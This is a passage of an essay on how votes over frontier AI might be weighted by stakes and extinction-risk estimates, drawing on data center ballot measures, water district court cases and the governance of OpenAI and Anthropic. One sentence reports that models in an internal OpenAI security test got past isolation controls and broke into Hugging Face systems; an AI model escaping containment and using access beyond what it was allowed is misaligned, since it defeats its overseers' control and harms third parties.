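One way to choose between forecasters is to check their records. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

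Forecasts for 2025 alone look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right and that most others were close. The median forecast for Cybench, another AI benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low.

Todd's finding counts against the skeptics' assumption of slow change and is a reason to take FRI's rapid scenario more seriously. Doing so would move the median expert's estimate from 2% toward 10%. But someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone. Progress in many AI capabilities was not among the questions that most usefully divided the two groups in 2023.

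### Does a possible harm count?

Before anyone can weight votes, they have to decide whether a chance of harm gives a person any say. Goodin would include everyone a decision might affect, but he also considered including only the people it actually affects, or only those it will probably affect.

Requiring an actual effect seems wrong, apart from the problem of knowing the outcome in advance. If someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and the chamber is empty, the stranger is unharmed but still had a right to refuse. Melissa Lane's view that exposure to a risk is itself a way of being affected leads to the same conclusion.

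If "probably" means more likely than not, a 20% risk of extinction would give nobody a say. We could lower the bar to 1%, but then the disagreement about the probability would lead to disagreement about who should have a vote. The median concerned participant would think the risk entitles everyone alive to a vote, and the median skeptic would think it entitles nobody.

Goodin's own test avoids this. The lowest estimate any of the 22 gave at the start was one in a billion, which is still a possibility, so all of them would have to include everyone. The drawback is that almost any decision could harm almost anyone. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* discusses "Pascal's mugging", the problem that a huge number of extremely improbable disasters could overwhelm sensible decision making. After *Nature* dismissed warnings about AI as fearmongering, *Big bang, low bar* replied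 that the bar for taking a possible catastrophe seriously should be low. That seems right for deciding what to investigate, but giving people a vote is a larger concession than investigating a risk.

The proportionality principle can make the concession smaller. If votes depend on expected losses, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 100 adds almost nothing to anyone's weight when other people have ordinary gains at stake. So the constituency can include everyone who might be affected, because far-fetched risks will carry little weight. But calculating the weights requires a probability, so we still have to choose between the skeptics' figure and the concerned group's.

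### Each voter's own estimate

Suppose a professional would gain 4 from a stronger model and lose 100 in an extinction. With the formula used for the hundred voters, their net stake depends on the risk they believe in. (The FRI estimates cover all AI until 2100, so using them for a single model is only an illustration.)

| Risk the voter believes in | Net stake | Vote on building |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.9 | for |
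| 2% | 1.9 | for |
| 3.8% | 0.05 | for |
| 10% | 6.4 | against |
| 20% | 16.8 | against |
| 50% | 48 | against |

If officials weighted each ballot by the voter's own estimate of the probability of extinction, a professional who estimated 20% would have more than four times as many votes as one who estimated 0.1%, even though their lives were otherwise identical. Someone who estimated 3.8% would have almost no say, even if they had thought about the question harder than anyone else.

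This is less arbitrary than it looks, because the vote always gives the same answer as the group's average belief when everybody has the same gains and losses and reports their beliefs honestly. Suppose a hundred people would each gain 4, and 80 of them believe the risk is 0.1% while 20 believe it is 20%. Building loses the vote by 336 to 312. The group's average estimate is about 4.1%, slightly above the 3.8% at which the risk stops being worth taking, so the average belief also counts against building.

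But honesty is hard to enforce. A voter who believed the risk was 0.1% but disliked the company could claim to be certain of extinction and get 100 votes, more than 25 honest professionals with the same belief combined. The company's supporters couldn't offset this by exaggerating in the other direction, because claiming there was no risk would raise their weight only from 3.9 to 4. Forecasting contests usually discourage exaggeration by rewarding accuracy after the event, but nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction.

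People who are sincerely alarmed would also get extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't give people extra votes for strong feelings, and it would be odd to make an exception for fear.

### An official figure

A government could instead announce one probability and use it to set everyone's weight. This removes the reward for exaggeration, but gives a great deal of power to whoever chooses the number. These would be the hundred voters' shares of the votes under an official figure close to the median of each FRI group:

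| | Official risk of 0.1% | Official risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten investors | 52% | 2% |
| Thirty professionals | 31% | 28% |
| Sixty bystanders | 17% | 70% |

People would still vote according to their own beliefs, which could make the result very strange. Suppose the official figure is 0.1% and the ten investors accept it, but the other ninety people believe the model has a 20% chance of killing them. The model would pass by 199 votes to 183. The ten would overrule the ninety, who would have so little voting power because an official disagreed with them about that chance.

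People have worried before about who makes such estimates. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* criticizes as naive the arguments that scientists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, made about the danger of their own experiment. They argued in effect that the chance of disaster was very small, or at worst comparable to natural extinction risks, so the experiment was safe enough. An AI company that supplied the official risk estimate for its own model would have a similar conflict of interest, with far more money involved. An independent panel would be better, but someone would have to appoint it, and panels drawn from the two halves of FRI's group would have produced estimates that differed by a factor of about 170.

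Superforecasters have good track records, but mostly on political events in the near future, and Todd found that they were among the worst at predicting recent AI progress. The safety researchers could still be wrong about extinction, because nobody has a track record of predicting it.

### A pooled figure

Combining many people's estimates would make the result depend less on any one estimate. However, different ways of combining them can lead to different decisions about whether to build the model.

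By the end of the FRI project, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned group was 2.4%. The median of all 22 estimates was therefore about 2.2%. The mean was about 12%, because a few estimates were very high. Building the model would benefit the hundred voters on balance if the risk was below about 2.5%, so they should build it if they use the median and reject it if they use the mean.

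The median is harder to manipulate, because people whose estimates are already above it can't raise it by exaggerating. For the same reason, it doesn't depend on whether the more worried half believes 3% or 50%, though that difference seems like it should matter in a vote on extinction.

Both figures also depend on who is in the pool. If FRI had recruited ten skeptics for every concerned participant, the mean would have been about 2.6%, and the median would have been a skeptic's estimate. Pooling all the voters' beliefs would avoid having to choose a panel, but taking their mean would again reward exaggeration.

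### Two refusals that add up to a yes

A subtler problem appears when officials pool people's beliefs and also add up their interests. Suppose the model affects only two people and, as before, each would lose 100 if it killed everyone. One would gain 24 from the model and believes the risk is 20%. The other would gain nothing and believes the risk is 0.1%.

Both oppose building it. The first expects to gain 0.8 × 24 = 19.2 and lose 20, a net loss of 0.8. The second has nothing to gain and expects to lose 0.1.

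An official who averaged their beliefs would get a risk of 10.05%. At that risk, the first person would have an expected net gain of 0.8995 × 24 − 10.05 ≈ 11.5, and the second would have an expected loss of 10.05. Together they would have an expected net gain of about 1.5, so the official would build a model that neither of them wanted. This happens because the calculation combines the first person's large gain with some of the second person's optimism, and neither person has both.

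The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that a better way of averaging can't solve this. Suppose a group derives its probabilities only from its members' probabilities, and its values only from its members' values. Suppose also that it accepts any probability all its members share, and never picks an option when everyone prefers another. Then the group's probabilities must always be those of one particular member, whatever the rest believe.

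One of these requirements has to be dropped, and the economist Philippe Mongin thought it could be the respect for unanimity. He called agreement "spurious" when people reach it through opposite beliefs and opposite interests that cancel out. Suppose a shareholder would gain 10 if a new model replaced office workers and lose 12 if it didn't, and a clerk's payoffs are the reverse. Each is 90% sure that things will go their way, so each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8, and both vote to build. At least one of them is badly wrong, and if the chances are actually even, both should expect to lose 1.

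An official who overrode the clerk and the shareholder would prevent something both might regret. Overriding two people who refuse to risk their lives seems much harder to justify, even if their refusal is spurious in the same sense, because they could change their minds and build the model later.

An actual vote can't produce this outcome, because if both people vote no, the proposal fails under any weights. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem no longer guarantees the best total when the weights come from a pooled probability and people vote according to their own. In the example with two refusals, nobody votes for the option with the higher total at the pooled risk.

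### Leaving it to the voters

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let people vote according to conflicting beliefs as long as those beliefs are reasonably informed. The FRI participants easily meet this condition, so it would be hard to say that either group should not vote according to its own estimate.

That settles how people may use their votes, but not how many votes each should get. One natural answer is to give everyone an equal vote if nobody can agree on a probability. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make an argument of the same form against ranking adults by moral competence. They also mention Jonathan Riley's claim that simple majority rule comes closest to adding up everyone's well-being when we can't compare one person's gains with another's.

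The example of the investors and bystanders shows when this argument works. An investor has 18 times as much at stake as a bystander if the risk is 0.1%, but a bystander has five times as much at stake as an investor if it is 20%. The order reverses at a risk of about 8.7%, so while reasonable people hold estimates on both sides of that figure, nobody can say which of the two should have more votes. If everyone agreed that the risk was between 0.1% and 1%, the investor would have at least nine times as much at stake on every estimate. Estimates could still differ by a factor of ten, but that disagreement would no longer be a reason for equal votes.

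Equal votes are also harder to manipulate, since neither exaggerated fears nor a convenient official figure would change anyone's weight. But they don't necessarily protect better against extinction, because they don't reflect how far above the acceptable level each opponent thinks the risk is. Suppose a hundred people would each gain 4, and 60 believe the risk is 0.1% while 40 believe it is 20%. With equal votes, they decide 60 to 40 to build the model, even though their average estimate is about 8%, more than twice the risk that would be worth taking. If officials weighted votes using each voter's own estimate, the proposal would fail by 672 to 234.

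A supermajority requirement would add the missing caution. If building needed two-thirds of the votes, the 60 in favor would not be enough. The permanence of extinction would justify this requirement, as it justified a fixed limit on the risk, whether or not votes are equal.

People can also agree about what to do without agreeing about the probability. One FRI skeptic wrote that for skeptics "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the right policy response would be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favor slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A person in a low-income country whose gain was 0.1, as in the earlier rough estimate, would vote against the model even at the skeptics'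 0.12%. Someone in a high-income country with a gain of 4.2 would vote for it at 0.12% and against it at 20%, so the dispute between forecasters matters most for the votes of people in rich countries.

Without a vote, the most optimistic builder tends to decide. This is the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several parties can each take a risky step alone, so that it happens if even one thinks it worthwhile. If each of the 22 participants could have built the model and expected to gain 4 from it, all eleven skeptics would have had a reason to go ahead, and the concerned group could not have stopped them.

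## Splitting the decision: the data center votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in about forty American communities had a say over data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Nobody has held a worldwide vote on whether to build a stronger model, but these local votes suggest another way to deal with unequal stakes. A society could split a decision into parts and let the people most affected by each part decide it, instead of weighting ballots.

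### Forty-one measures in ten states

In *Data Centers on the Ballot*, Montminy (2026) counts 41 local measures on data centers that day. Voters limited data centers in 40 of them. Ohio had 21, Illinois had seven, and the rest were in California, Florida, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin.

The measures ranged from outright bans to advisory questions. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Granville, Piqua and Urbana in Ohio banned all data centers, while Conneaut and Defiance banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. A community in Wisconsin now requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Four townships in Madison County, Illinois, held advisory votes on whether to permit data centers, and Bloomington held one on whether to pause them. The only result that favored the industry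 came from Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial developments.

A habit of voting no can't explain these results, because voters said yes to 27 of the 41 measures. A yes vote meant limiting data centers in 28 of the measures and allowing or supporting them in the other 13. Voters said yes to all of the 28 except Harwood's, and no to the other 13.

About 77% of voters opposed data center development, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). This probably overstates national opposition, because votes tend to happen where opponents have already organized. Of 38 measures counted in September, 31 had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions. Still, in an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building data centers.

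Voters complained most about utility bills, water and air pollution. Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door. Trapnell also lists noise and land use, and notes that the projects can bring jobs, investment and property tax. Texas had no such measure that day, but people there objected to tax breaks. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that the state's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost almost $3.3 billion, and interviews an organizer who says rural voters connected the exemption with school closures.

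Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also mentions concern about how fast AI infrastructure is expanding, so some people may have used a vote about a building to express a view about AI. But they had no say over what a company trains inside the building. Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), lists the kinds of question it includes, such as bans, megawatt limits, zoning and agreements with developers, and none concerns the models. A 25-megawatt limit applies equally to a center that trains a frontier model and one that stores photographs.

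### Six parts of one decision

Siting is only one part of a decision about frontier AI. There are at least five others, and they affect different people.

| Part | Whom it affects most | Who mostly decides it now |
|---|---|---|
| Siting | neighbors, and people who share the power grid or water supply | local governments, sometimes voters |
| Training | investors, and everyone if a dangerous model escapes control | the company |
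| Use inside the company | staff, people whose systems the model can reach, and everyone if it helps build a dangerous successor | the company |
| Release | users, victims of misuse, rival companies | the company, within some laws |
| Use at work | workers and customers | employers |
| Safety limits | everyone alive | companies, with governments starting to set rules |

Julie Bolthouse of a Virginia conservation group says in Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) that local governments are "really the only ones who can turn down a data center project". Bolthouse expects them to judge a data center as they would a Walmart, which is reasonable for noise and traffic but doesn't address extinction.

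OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, treats research, use by staff and release as separate stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During research, the company keeps the model off the live internet. Once employees use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Outside testers also examine the most capable models before release, because release brings in far more users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm.

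All these decisions remain inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The law Amodei outlined in November would bring in outsiders earlier by placing evaluators inside a company, where they could watch training and internal use as well as release. How much they see would depend on the terms of their access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

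### What splitting could achieve

Matching each part of a decision to a constituency resembles subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest community able to deal with a matter should decide it. The European Union's treaties use subsidiarity to divide power between the Union and its member states. For frontier AI, it would let towns decide about noise, let workers and employers decide about AI in their workplace, and give everyone alive an equal vote on extinction.

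Splitting the decision can achieve some of the effects of weighted voting without anyone measuring stakes. Suppose a data center would harm each of 1,000 neighbors by 10 units and benefit each of 50 million other people by 0.0001 units, through slightly better AI services. The neighbors would lose 10,000 units in total and everyone else would gain 5,000. In a national vote with one vote each, the neighbors would lose by 50 million to 1,000. If votes were weighted by stakes, the neighbors would win by 10,000 to 5,000. A vote among the neighbors alone would have the same outcome, and the town would only need to know roughly who lives nearby.

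The substitute is crude, because the neighbors would refuse even if everyone else gained 0.0003 each, or 15,000 in total. But the right to refuse would let them bargain. The developer could pay each neighbor a little more than 10 and still leave most people better off.

Splitting the decision also seems to help when the risk is extinction. Among the hundred voters who considered a stronger model, the thirty professionals had almost no say at a risk of 3.8%, because their gains nearly offset their danger. In a separate vote on the danger alone, each of the hundred would have the same 3.8 at stake and so an equal vote. Officials wouldn't have to choose between net and gross stakes, or compare a higher electricity bill with a small chance of death.

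Some parts of the decision are not fully separate, and even the local harms cover different areas. Noise affects a street, water use affects everyone who draws on the same supply, and power demand can raise bills across a region. Mahoney writes that data centers have helped push up utility prices nationwide. Higher bills, voters' most common complaint, may therefore be the harm a town can do least about, since a data center in the next county could raise them just as much.

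### Yes to the gains, no to the risk

The same model produces both the gains and the risk of extinction. Suppose the ten investors and thirty professionals live in one country, the sixty bystanders live elsewhere, and the model again carries a 1% risk. The country votes on whether it wants the model's gains, and the whole world votes on whether to accept the risk.

The country votes yes by 40 to 0, because everyone in it would gain. The world votes no by 100 to 0, because nobody has a reason to accept a risk of death considered apart from the gains. Even the investors can vote for the gains on one ballot and against the risk on the other. Nobody can carry out both decisions, and weighting the votes can't resolve the conflict when both results are unanimous.

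If the world's vote prevails, nobody may build a model that carries any risk, even one in a billion. At a 1% risk, the hundred voters would give up a total expected benefit of 157. If the country's vote prevails, the vote on risk has no effect. The country would still vote 40 to 0 for the gains at a 5% risk, where total expected losses exceed total expected gains by 253.

This is worse in one way than the paradox of the referenda, in which separate votes choose a package that everyone dislikes but that officials could still carry out. The results of these two votes can't both be carried out, because one approves a goal and the other rejects what that goal requires.

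A sensible person decides how much risk to accept by considering what they would get in return. In his September essay, Amodei likewise considers both, writing that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits but that building it too fast would be reckless. His November essay makes a more useful point here, which is that people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to. Voters could then decide how much risk to allow, rather than whether they like risk, but they would still need to consider the gains when setting that limit.

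### Who draws the parts

Someone has to divide the decision and write each question, and this person can often control the outcome. Political scientists call this agenda control.

*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) describes two questions set for December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas, on up to $55 billion in bonds to finance a data center project. Neither was a direct vote on whether to build it, so a resident who disliked the data center but had no objection to the bonds, or the reverse, had no accurate way to vote. In Hollis, Maine, the town's board lowered the minimum size of data center covered by a proposed pause from 25,000 square feet to 2,500 about a month before the vote, which could change the answer of anyone who objected only to large ones.

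The order of votes matters too. Suppose three equally large groups are choosing whether to build a model quickly, slowly or never.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | quickly | slowly | never |
| Cautious builders | slowly | never | quickly |
| Opponents who fear a rival | never | quickly | slowly |

The opponents would rather nobody built the model, but they prefer building it quickly to building it slowly because they think a slow build would let a hostile government finish first. Two of the three groups prefer quickly to slowly, two prefer slowly to never, and two prefer never to quickly. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who wants the model built quickly can get that result by holding the first vote between slowly and never.

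Weighting votes by stakes would remove this cycle if the same people voted each time and their weights matched their stakes in each pair of options. When the decision is split, different people vote at different stages, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem no longer applies to the decision as a whole.

Money already spent can change the result even when no cycle exists. Suppose investors would spend 60 to train a model and earn 70 if the company released it, while the release would leave everyone else 20 worse off. If everyone votes before training starts, with votes weighted by stakes, the investors have 10 at stake and the others have 20, so the project is voted down. This is the right result, because the project would lose 10 overall.

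Suppose instead that the company decides about training and everyone votes only on release. By the time of the vote, the 60 spent on training is gone whether or not the release passes. The investors stand to gain 70 from the release and the others stand to lose 20, so it passes. This is the right result at that point, because the 60 can no longer be saved. The investors can foresee this, so they will pay for the training, and a project that should never have started goes ahead even though each decision was sensible on its own.

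Companies sometimes resist this pressure. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But delaying a finished model is much easier than abandoning it.

In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose by roughly two to one to restrict future data centers (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). This vote also came too late to give residents the same choice about the data center project the city already had.

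A vote on release can also miss the danger. In July 2026, models in an internal OpenAI security test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI didn't plan to release. If the public could vote only on releases, it would not have voted on that model.

Existing rules draw this line in a similar place. The legal risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models but only some cases of internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes more for the company itself, arguing that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. A company would then have to make its safety argument while it could still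 stop the run, although documents alone wouldn't give outsiders a veto.

### Where a refused project goes

A town that votes against a data center may only move it to another town. Suppose a developer could build in any of twenty towns, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that all twenty refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the developer has about an 88% chance of finding a site.

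The town that accepts a data center may do so because it needs the tax revenue more than other towns do, or because its residents have less time to organize, rather than because they object least. Mahoney writes that data centers are already more likely to be in communities of color, and that Black environmental activists have long demanded a say in whether such facilities get built. Local votes would give them that say, but the right to refuse is worth less to a town that can't afford to give up the tax revenue.

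Moving the data center away from Granville would solve the residents' noise problem, which depends on distance, but it would not reduce their risk of extinction, because a dangerous model trained in another state would threaten them just as much.

Enough refusals could still affect AI itself. *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*, by the government relations firm MultiState, warns that construction restrictions could substantially reduce AI capacity. This would be an odd way to control extinction risk, though someone worried about that risk might welcome it. A few thousand people could slow AI for the whole world over concerns about their water supply, and a quieter, more efficient data center would remove their objection without making the models it runs any safer.

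A statewide rule would close off more sites at once. Supporters of an Ohio constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts failed to collect enough signatures in 2026 and are aiming for 2027, according to Montminy. Even with a ban in Ohio, developers could still build in Indiana, or in another country if the whole United States refused. Moving a project may be acceptable when the harms are local, since another place may want the jobs more, but it does not reduce a risk that everyone shares.

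### A safety limit first

These problems suggest that everyone should first vote on a limit to the risk of extinction, with one equal vote each, and that smaller constituencies should then decide the rest within that limit. A country could refuse a model that the limit allowed, and a town could refuse a data center, but neither could approve anything above the limit.

Amodei's proposals have part of this structure. He wants federal safety law to be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees. But a federal law would be a decision for the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Congress would also make that decision without a popular vote.

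Putting the limit first removes the contradictory orders. In each later vote, countries can choose only among options that satisfy the limit, so a country that votes for the gains is voting for those available at an acceptable risk. Setting the limit before training also prevents money already spent from influencing it.

A limit also leaves less room for agenda control, because it is a single number. Someone who doesn't yet know how risky the next model will be should ask for a limit equal to the highest risk they would accept. Voters can then be ranked from strictest to most permissive, and the middle voter's preferred limit wins whatever order the proposals come in. This would not hold if only one country adopted the limit, because the opponents who feared a rival would prefer no limit to a strict one. They would no longer have that reason if the limit applied everywhere.

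But among the hundred voters, the person in the middle is a bystander, who opposes even a perfectly safe model. The bystanders would therefore set the limit at zero, using a vote about extinction to protect their jobs and electricity bills. If they knew in advance that each of them would gain 1 instead of losing 1, they would raise the limit to about 1%.

This is a reason not to leave everything else until later. The limit should come before anyone spends money on training, but people need some assurance about the other parts of the decision before they can choose a limit sensibly. A guaranteed right to refuse a local data center would help, as would a promise to compensate people who lose work.

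The wording of the limit matters as much as its level. Forecasters disagree so widely that a company could comply with a 1% limit by choosing a forecaster whose estimate falls below it. Rules about conduct are easier to check. OpenAI already trains without live internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Everyone could vote to make practices like these compulsory, though somebody would still have to judge how much they reduce the risk. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, a question that would apply to drafting the rules as well as enforcing them.

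A limit for each model would also be easy to get around. Ten models that each carried an independent 1% risk would carry a combined risk of about 9.6%, so the limit would hardly constrain a company that could divide one project into ten. The limit would therefore have to apply to the combined risk from all companies' models over some period, and every company would have to stop once that total reached the limit.

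Somebody would then have to divide the permitted risk among companies and countries. Splitting the decision makes the most sense here, because if the total will be used anyway, the danger to a farmer in Malawi is the same whichever company gets the permission. The remaining dispute is mostly about gains, jobs and local harms, which affect some people much more than others.

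## Stakes people chose: landowners and AI shareholders

Nobody chooses to face a risk of extinction, but many of the people with the most to gain from AI chose their stake by investing in it. American courts have had to decide whether buying a stake should bring extra votes. In parts of the dry West, landowners elect the boards that manage water, and those with more land have more votes.

### One vote per hundred dollars

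The Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District in California covered 193,000 acres of rich farmland. Only 77 people lived there, 18 of them children, and most residents worked for one of the four companies that farmed 85% of the land. Only landowners could vote for the district's directors, with one vote for each $100 of assessed land value. Landowners could be companies, and they didn't have to live in the district. The J. G. Boswell Company, for example, had 37,825 votes.

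Some landowners and residents sued, arguing that the rule violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which requires one person, one vote in electing state legislatures. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule 6–3 in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973).

Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, reasoned that the district did little except store and deliver water for farming. It ran no schools, roads or police. Landowners paid for its projects in proportion to the benefit to their land, so no one paid merely for living there. The latest project, which connected the basin to the state aqueduct, cost $13.26 an acre. Boswell had to pay $817,685, or about $22 for each of its votes. Three owners of tiny plots had one vote each and had to pay $46 in total, or about $15 a vote. For this project, votes were roughly proportional to what each landowner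 had to pay.

Rehnquist also argued that landowners would not have let the district borrow against their land unless they had a dominant voice in running it. He granted that the district's decisions might affect residents, but said the same was true of shoppers in distant cities who bought food grown there. This is a fair objection to giving everyone affected an equal vote, but a weaker one to giving votes in proportion to stakes, because a shopper who might pay a penny more for tomatoes would have almost no weight, while a resident could have a lot.

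Small landowners had some protection. A new project needed a majority of the voters as well as a majority of the votes, and the 189 smallest landowners, who owned 2.34% of the land, were about half the voters. But this rule didn't apply to electing directors, and it didn't protect residents without land.

### The flood of 1969

Justice Douglas's dissent described how the directors had used their power. In 1952 the district had avoided a flood by storing water from one of the basin's four rivers in nearby Buena Vista Lake. When a great flood came in 1969, the board voted 6 to 4 to set aside a motion to do so again. Douglas wrote that this was because Boswell, which dominated the board, leased farmland in the Buena Vista basin and would have lost the next season's crops there. The flood covered 88,000 acres, almost half the district.

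One of the plaintiffs, a resident named Ellison, had no vote because he owned no farmland. His home was 15½ feet below the flood's highest level, and Douglas warned that a broken levee would threaten houses and lives. The majority treated flood control as incidental to the district's work, which hardly addresses the danger to residents like Ellison.

Land value was a reasonable measure of a landowner's stake in a canal, but directors elected on that basis also decided about floods, in which people had very different things at stake. Boswell wasn't even protecting its own land in the district when it left Buena Vista dry. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule would avoid the mistake of using land value for both kinds of decision, because it measures stakes separately for each choice. The 59 adult residents would have needed about 641 votes each to match Boswell, the number that came with $64,000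 worth of land. That may not be too many for a decision about whether their homes would flood, but it would be absurd for one about who pays for a canal.

The rule also gave Boswell control out of proportion to its share of the land. It owned about a third of the district, but Douglas wrote that its votes were enough to choose a majority of the board. The district had held no election since 1947.

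Douglas wanted equal votes for all landowners, tenants and residents. This would have protected Ellison better, but it would have let people who paid almost nothing approve a $2.5 million project and leave Boswell with a third of the bill. Separate votes on canals and floods would have matched voting power to stakes more closely than the district's rule or Douglas's.

### A water district for half of Arizona

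Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Ball v. James* (1981). The Salt River district in Arizona delivered water to the owners of 236,000 acres, but it also sold electricity to hundreds of thousands of people, and almost half the state's population lived within its boundaries. Landowners' votes depended mainly on how many acres they owned. The justices upheld this rule 5 to 4. They reasoned that people who bought electricity were merely customers, while landowners had put up their land as security for the district's bonds and were the only residents who had ever contributed capital.

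By then, the landowners still got votes for bearing a risk, but electricity customers' payments had removed most of it. About 98% of the district's revenue came from selling electricity, and that revenue had covered all the payments on the bonds secured by the landowners' land. The landowners' association had last asked its members for money in 1951.

Justice Powell, who agreed with the majority, relied on a different safeguard. Everyone in Arizona could vote for the state legislature, which could change the district's rules. The legislature had already added four board seats for which each landowner had one vote, though people without land still couldn't vote for any of the directors.

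### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

Most companies allocate votes much like the Tulare district, with one vote per share instead of one per $100 of land. Two of the leading AI companies have departed from this, partly to stop investors from having the final say.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the company and Microsoft owns 27%, but only the foundation appoints the board (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*). In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

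Anthropic went public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes who owns and controls it now. The founders' shareholding in this table is a rough estimate based on the October filing.

| Holder | Share of the stock | Formal power |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | about 10% | 50.1% of the general vote, through one special share |
| Amazon | 14.6% | no general vote |
| Google | 13.4% | no general vote |
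| Others with ordinary shares | much of the rest | most of the remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | no claim on profits | elects four of the seven directors |

Shareholders elect the other three directors in the general vote, so the founders can choose all three if they agree. If most of the founders can't agree, their special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shares' votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The special share lapses once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

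The trust's power doesn't come from a financial stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. It also says the company has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and against a public purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives people outside the company some consideration but doesn't give them a vote.

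They don't choose the trustees either; the existing trustees do. In October, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust isn't public. The current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the board looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety, and that the founders and employees together could overrule it.

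The OpenAI Foundation has a different weakness: it has a large financial stake in the company it is supposed to control. Its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and it gave about $41 million in grants that year. A safety decision that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% could cost the foundation about 40 times what it gave in grants. This gives it a strong financial reason to avoid such a decision, though its charitable purpose may make it more willing than an ordinary investor to accept the loss.

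Formal control can also fail under pressure. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The investors and employees had no formal power to reverse the decision, but they could threaten to take their money or work elsewhere, while the people who would face the risks of OpenAI's models had no comparable threat. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls this episode when asking who could say no at Anthropic.

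### Proportional among the owners

Brighouse and Fleurbaey can consistently treat shareholder votes as an example of their principle and the capitalist firm as a violation of it. A shareholder who owns ten times as much stock as another has roughly ten times as much at stake in the company's profits, so having ten times as many votes fits the principle. But workers, neighbors and people endangered by the company's product also have stakes in what it does, and they usually have no votes. The Tulare district likewise gave landowners votes roughly in proportion to their stakes and gave Ellison none.

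Since Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't measure stakes in money, a billionaire's extra billion might count for less than a worker's job. They also doubt that efficiency requires bosses to have all the power, citing evidence that firms do better when workers have more autonomy and a democratic say. Anthropic will give its employees shares with votes on limited matters. This is a small step toward giving workers a say, but people outside the company don't get these votes.

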